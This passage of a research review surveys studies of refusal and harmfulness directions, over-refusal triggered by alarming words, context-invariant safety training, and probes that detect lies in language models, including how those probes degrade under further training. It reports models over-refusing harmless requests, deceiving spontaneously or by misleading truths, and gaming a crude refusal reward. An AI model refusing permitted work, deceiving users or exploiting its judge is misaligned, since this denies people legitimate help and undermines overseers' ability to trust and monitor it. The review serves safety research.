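In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by their effect on the model's behaviour instead of by comparing average activations. They found several independent directions that influence refusal, and cones in which every direction does, so finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't show that it is the only one. They also showed that two perpendicular directions need not be independent, because changing the activations along one can alter the effect of the other in later layers.

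Harm may be even less unified. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* followed Olmo 3 7B through training and found that its directions for different kinds of harm shared a structured space but did not merge into one, which resembles the partial overlap between kinds of lie. A probe trained on one category of harm could therefore miss another, even if every harmful example in its training data were perfectly matched with a harmless one.

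*HARC* (2026) accepts that harmfulness and refusal are separable and trains models to couple them more closely.

### Over-refusal as a learned shortcut

Over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, is the behavioural counterpart of a contaminated probe. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced it to harmless parts of the harmful requests used in safety training. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". If every training request with these phrases ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse in response to the phrases themselves.

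One study used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request while keeping the rest. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6 percent of these harmless versions. After training on harmful requests and Alpaca, it refused 71.4 percent. It refused fewer, 45.4 percent, of the looser rewrites that dropped some of the original details, as one would expect if the model had learned those details as cues for refusal.

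They then replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 twins that the model should answer. The table shows the same model's refusal rates in percent, where lower is better.

| Harmless test set | Before safety training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench hard prompts | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM-8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |

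The comparison makes the twins look somewhat better than they are, because a model that refuses 96 percent of school mathematics problems is an unusually bad baseline. With the twins, the share of requests that the model failed to refuse also rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent on one set of harmful requests. Still, 248 close counterexamples worked better than thousands of unrelated ones, as the margin calculation for probes would suggest.

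A single word can cause a model to refuse a harmless prompt. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one word with a synonym. The best replacement they found lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

They also measured how alarming words change a model's activations. They used 24 pairs of an alarming and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden", and appended each word to each of 96 prompts. Subtracting the activations for the neutral word removed the effect of adding any word at all. At the alarming word itself, most of the remaining difference was specific to that word. Near the end of the prompt, different alarming words shifted the activations in a similar direction, and this shift predicted changes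 in refusal for new words and prompts.

When Zhang and colleagues appended strongly alarming words to harmless prompts, the model treated the word as part of the request in 98.6 percent of the resulting refusals. It may therefore have refused what it took to be a different request, rather than reacting to irrelevant vocabulary. The synonym replacements are better evidence of a shortcut because they preserve the meaning.

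In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the harmless instructions that a model refuses probably contain more alarming words than usual, and the harmful ones that it accepts probably contain fewer. The grouping of these cases by refusal at the end of the prompt could therefore partly reflect wording. At the end of the instruction, these cases grouped by harm, which is the opposite of what wording would predict, so the harmfulness signal there is more convincing.

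### Training for the same behaviour in every wording

A model can also fail in the other direction, by refusing a blunt harmful request but answering a disguised version. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, want a model's behaviour to depend on the intent of a request and not on its presentation, which they call the context. For each intent they write several prompts. Some are multiple-choice questions or have another strict format, so a simple program can check the answer. Others are open-ended, and a language model must judge the reply, which makes the reward less reliable.

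Let R_c be the risk in context c, meaning the average reward with its sign reversed. An existing method called V-REx minimises the average risk plus λ times the variance of the risks across contexts. With a reliable context a and an open one o, this is

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)².

The penalty shrinks if the open context improves, but also if the reliable one gets worse. With λ = 4, R_a = 0.1 and R_o = 0.6, the objective is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If R_a alone rises to 0.3, the objective falls to 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54, so training can reward the model for doing worse on the checkable questions. In general, raising R_a slightly lowers the objective when λ exceeds 1/(R_o − R_a), which is 2 here.

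Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), treats the reliable contexts as anchors. Its penalty is

Σ (R_c − τ)², summed over the open contexts,

where τ is the anchor's current risk. Training treats τ as a fixed number when it computes the penalty's gradient, so the penalty gives the model no direct reason to get worse on the anchor. If an open reply earns less than the anchor, the penalty pushes its reward up. If it earns more, the penalty pushes it down, on the theory that the model may be exploiting the judge.

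Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics together. They compared AIR with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rates several replies to the same prompt against each other. The table gives the safety results in percent. Group accuracy counts an intent as correct only if the model handles every version of it correctly. The new prompts came from different models and generation procedures than the familiar ones.

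| Training | Familiar prompts, accuracy | Familiar prompts, group accuracy | New prompts, accuracy | New prompts, group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82.2 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 60.8 |

AIR raised group accuracy by an average of 12.7 percentage points on familiar prompts and 33.5 on new ones across safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. V-REx did little harm in mathematics, where programs can check most answers. This supports the explanation that unequal reliability causes its failure. In another test, the researchers replaced the judge with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". The models trained with GRPO and AIR both learned to satisfy the rule, but only the AIR model also did well under a strict judge.

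AIR uses the idea from invariant learning that behaviour should be stable across environments, but unlike IRM it compares only average rewards. These can be equal in two contexts even if the model uses different cues in each. Contexts can also differ in difficulty, as the environments in the regression example did, so AIR may discourage a good open-ended reply because the multiple-choice version was harder. AIR also uses outside knowledge about which context to trust, which IRM does not.

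The safety prompts come from AdvBench, so the intent behind every one is harmful. The contexts vary the wording of these requests but include no harmless requests in the same disguises. A model could learn to refuse whenever it recognises a typical disguise, and the safety scores would not reveal this. The mathematics results show that the model still answers ordinary questions, but not that it answers harmless questions with alarming wording. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises to each group would test this directly.

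### Harm compared with honesty

Harm seems easier to isolate than honesty. Researchers can write closely matched harmless versions of harmful requests, as Wu and Wei did on a large scale, and a person can check the labels by reading both versions. Researchers can therefore add the missing combinations of harm and wording before they train a probe, but no such edit can do this for lies. Refusal is harder to control, but researchers can run many prompts and sort them by the model's response, as Zhao and colleagues did.

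Matched pairs of statements can still differ in properties other than harm. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) paired harmful statements about groups of people with versions negated by "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with a meaningless string. This made the separation worse in models that had separated the original pairs well, so the probes were not simply detecting an extra word. But a statement that one group is inferior to others is false as well as harmful, and its negation is true, so the pairs don't separate harm from falsehood.

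Some requests are harmful only in context. A nurse and someone planning a poisoning may ask the same question about a medicine, and no edit to the question will separate the two cases. A harm probe then has to rely on clues about the person asking, and the harm label can be as uncertain as the label for a lie.

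## Where honesty differs from the image benchmarks

In Waterbirds, everyone agrees which bird a picture shows, "waterbird" has one meaning, and a beak looks the same in a new set of photographs. The results on balancing, erasure and stable features rely on these conditions. With honesty, researchers disagree about the labels, the word may refer to several things, and further training can move a feature to a different direction in the activations.

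### What counts as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling a reply as strategically deceptive therefore requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

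A model may give a false reply as a learned response, without trying to deceive anyone. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

A false reply may also be role-play. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

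Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When its system prompt said it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. It was easier to persuade when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest answer.

One reply is to choose a target that doesn't involve intentions, as von Klinski and colleagues do with the default assistant's belief. They check this belief by sampling the assistant's answer to each question five times, and they argue that a user who reads a falsehood faces much the same risk whatever the model's reason for writing it. Such a target makes the labels much easier to check, at least for questions with known answers. Smith and colleagues think it could be useful, but they point out that it's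 still unclear whether a character's lines in a story count as false statements by the model, or whether the model keeps its default belief when given the prompt.

Another reply is to identify deception from the model's written reasoning, since a written plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But a detector tested only on such cases may be detecting the written plan rather than the deception. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but nobody could show this without examples of strategic deception. Their argument is strongest against claims that a probe would catch a scheming model, and weaker against using a probe to catch, say, false statements about a company's products.

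### Misleading with the truth

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, raises the opposite problem, deception without any false statement. His example is the court case *Bronston v. United States*. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. His answer was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

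Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a true but misleading answer. He told three models to deceive without lying and gave them two examples. Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B picked it 67 times. Mistral 7B picked it 22 times, fewer than the 32 expected from random choice.

He then trained truth probes on true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers to questions, and tested them on the three kinds of answer in the same format. The table shows the percentage of answers each probe flagged.

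| Model | Format | False | Misleading | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Alone | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama | Dialogue | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemma | Alone | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma | Dialogue | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral | Alone | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral | Dialogue | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |

Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may partly detect deceptiveness. They may also detect only that a reply doesn't answer the question. For example, when the question is what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Adding honest but irrelevant answers would help separate the two explanations. Berger also acknowledges that models choosing from a list under instructions may be showing a reflex or playing a role.

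A lie detector could still help with such cases if someone asks follow-up questions and applies the detector to the answers, as Smith and colleagues suggest. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he had ever had a personal account, Bronston would have had to lie, admit it or refuse to answer. But the examiner has to know what to ask. Berger would prefer to train probes on what the model represents its listener as believing and compare that with what the model represents as true, though he hasn't tested this.

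### Spurious relative to what?

The choice of target changes which replies count as positive examples:

| Case | States what the model would otherwise call false | Tries to create a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as a flat-earther | Yes | Probably not |
| Gives Alice wrong answers by reflex | Yes | Probably not |
| Gemini says that it is Qwen | Yes | Probably not |
| Misleads with a true statement | No | Yes |
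| Plays a trader and denies using a tip | Yes | Disputed |

If a probe is meant to detect false statements, role-play is a spurious feature, and a good probe should flag the flat-earther. Falsity is spurious if the probe is meant to detect attempts to create a false belief. It usually accompanies deception, as grass accompanies cows, but Bronston deceived with a true statement. For this second target, role-play is useful evidence that a false statement may be innocent.

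A feature is therefore spurious only relative to a target, and the same probe or training set can be clean for one target and contaminated for the other. Erasing falsity from the activations might improve a detector of deceptive intent but would destroy a detector of false statements. Group labels and worst-group accuracy also depend on the target, so researchers should decide how to label disputed cases like these before they collect data. Otherwise they can't tell whether a probe that doesn't flag the flat-earther's sincere claim has failed.

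### Lies that nobody asked for

Probe training data often comes from models told to lie, because such data is easy to produce and the instruction supplies the label. But a monitor mainly needs to catch lies that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a fact and asked a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and a second language model judged whether it had.

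| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The last row gives Luikham's best result for that kind of transfer, from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the reply. Telling the types of deception apart was much harder. A probe trained on instructed replies recognised only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

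The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Random directions would give about 0.01, so the two clearly overlap, but a cosine of 0.5 means only a quarter of either direction's squared length lies along the other.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them generalises better than one trained on instructed deception. The difference may also arise because the instruction predicts every label in the instructed data. A probe trained on spontaneous lies can't use that shortcut, but it could use a simpler one, since honest replies disclose the stated fact and deceptive ones hide or change it. A classifier that reads only the text would show how much this matters. The study also used only one model, with scenarios that another model wrote.

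Incorrect labels for spontaneous lies can make a detector look worse than it is. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) includes several examples of unprompted lies that the detector missed. In one, a religious leader asks a logistics system about the safety of donated shipments, some of which had contained explosives. The detector assigned a 0.09 probability of being a lie to both the reply labelled truthful and the reply labelled deceptive. The reply labelled deceptive also tells him that explosives had passed through undetected. Since the two replies say nearly the same thing, the error may be in the label rather than the detector.

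*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies falsehoods that models produce without researchers instructing or training them to lie. Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they seem to have the knowledge. Probes trained on contrasting instructions could detect these falsehoods. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own reply, but in a 32-billion-parameter model they did worse than that method.

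This is encouraging for probes trained on instructed lies, but the test was lenient. The researchers chose the instructions and the layer based on performance on evaluation data, which included questions on censored topics. They also excluded replies on which their accuracy measures disagreed. A censored answer may also be a trained reflex rather than a strategy by the standards of Smith and colleagues.

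Comparisons between kinds of lie also need to control for how often the model lies. Jayabahu trained a Llama model with rewards to deceive rivals, and a truth probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.000 on rival trials. When the same base model was instructed to deceive instead, the probe score was at least 0.985. The instructed model also lied less reliably, so this gap doesn't show on its own that learned and instructed deception differ. In pairs of models from other families that always lied to rivals and never to allies, the probe score was 0.000 for both kinds of deception.

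### A model that changes under the probe

Invariance theory allows features to occur in different combinations in different environments. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, however, a single fixed function turns the features into the input. A new photo collection fits this assumption well enough because, even if it has more cows on beaches, the pixels still represent cows in the same way. Training a language model changes the function, so the same sentence produces different activations afterwards.

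For example, let a lie add (1, 0) to the activations and role-play add (0, 1). The probe (1, 0) is clean. If further training rotates everything by 90 degrees, a lie adds (0, 1) and role-play adds (−1, 0). The old probe no longer responds to lies, and it gives lower scores to role-play. If most lies occur in role-play, its AUROC therefore falls below 0.5, even though the model represents lying as clearly as before. No direction in this plane is clean both before and after the rotation, so treating the two versions of the model as environments for IRM wouldn't help. A space with thousands of dimensions may contain such a direction, but it isn't guaranteed to.

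*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied probes under reinforcement learning. According to Jayabahu, the mean AUROC outside the probe's own domain fell to 0.376 across four models, although training never optimised against the probe. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261. A monitor can therefore fail even when the model isn't rewarded for evading it. A mean below 0.5 suggests that some probes ranked examples in reverse, so the information may still have been present.

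In a separate experiment, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones,

h_old ≈ A·h_new + c.

This mapping needs no labels. Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restored its performance in all nine cases, and rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. In these cases, the activations still contained the information, but in a form the old probe didn't match. Such a map can't restore a feature that training has removed, and it may be inaccurate for lies if the paired texts contain few of them.

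Drift may also depend on how far training changes the model's behaviour. In three of Jayabahu's training runs, the final-layer probe collapsed only when the model deceived rivals almost every time, and the truth could still be read from the middle layers.

In their study of lie detectors in preference learning, Hollinsworth and colleagues limited how far reinforcement learning could move a model's output probabilities from those of a reference model. They also avoided the problem of features changing during training by running the trained model's replies through the original model and probing the original's activations. For models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, this gave the same estimates of undetected deception, within error, as a new probe on the trained model. The original model's features are fixed, but it receives only the text of a reply. If the trained model represents a statement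 as false and the original doesn't, this method may miss the lie.

### Readable features and used features

A probe can detect a feature that the model never uses. Features that the model uses might be more reliable in new settings, because its behaviour depends on them. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly.

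One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies within a given range. An algorithm for this compares the price with each limit and combines the results. The method has these steps:

1. Find the part of the activations that carries one of these results. Copying that part from one prompt into another should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.
2. For a new prompt, copy the same part into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
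3. Predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct if the copied part has the expected effect.

Huang and colleagues then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency symbol or the language of the names. Their method gave the best predictions in eight of ten tests. Part of its success may come from the copying procedure, so a fairer test of the features applies the same kind of linear probe to different parts of the activations. Over the ten tests, probes on the causally used features averaged an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for probes on the last token of the prompt. All of the gain came from three tasks. The scores were almost identical on the other two, whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand.

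Causal influence isn't sufficient either. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answers but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

These results concern correct answers, and nobody has a comparable algorithm to look for when a model lies. A spurious feature can also cause a lie. For example, a feature that represents the instruction to lie does so when the model obeys that instruction.

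In Luikham's experiments, directions computed at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, steered the model best. Detection worked better at other tokens, and a probe at this one could hardly predict spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). On the spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous one raised it to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect.

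Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97 percent of the spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, but subtracting random directions of the same size did so in 35 percent of cases. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any way, and the direction is less specific to deception than the 97 percent figure alone would suggest.

### What is easier with language models

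Moving a statement to a new context may only require a new sentence in the prompt, which is easier than cutting a bird out of a photograph. Von Klinski and colleagues changed the context to separate truth from two properties that usually accompany it. In one test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. In another, a scoring rule and several wrongly answered examples make the false answer more probable than the true one. Their copy of the instruction-based probe had an AUROC of 0.747 on the first test and 0.399 on the second. The probe they trained with true answers that disobeyed instructions scored 1.000 on both.

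Such tests cover only the companions someone has thought of. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on both of these tests and on the bracket test. But it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, so it must depend on something else nobody has identified.

Rerunning a model with one thing changed could also help with the labels. Smith and colleagues recommend telling a strategy from a reflex by changing what the model believes and watching how its behaviour changes. For example, a researcher could tell the trading model that its manager has already seen the insider tip. If the model still denies having received the tip, the denial is more likely to be a reflex.

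Repeated runs can also show what information a model contains. Casademunt and colleagues asked their smaller Qwen model each question ten times, and its answers included 26 percent of the relevant facts. After they fine-tuned it on honesty data unrelated to the censored topics, its answers included 73 percent, so the extra facts must already have been in the model.

Editing a prompt is harder to control than editing a photograph. Pasting a duck onto a meadow leaves the duck unchanged, but adding a sentence to a prompt can change the model's beliefs or lead it to role-play. Smith and colleagues had this difficulty with Gemini, which almost always dropped its role in the MASK scenarios when told it could stop role-playing, but continued to identify as Qwen.

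Intervening on the activations avoids part of this problem, because the words stay the same while one component changes. A researcher could add a role-play direction to the activations for an honest reply and check whether an honesty probe's output changes. But this needs a role-play direction that doesn't also contain some dishonesty, and finding one is as hard as finding a direction for honesty alone.
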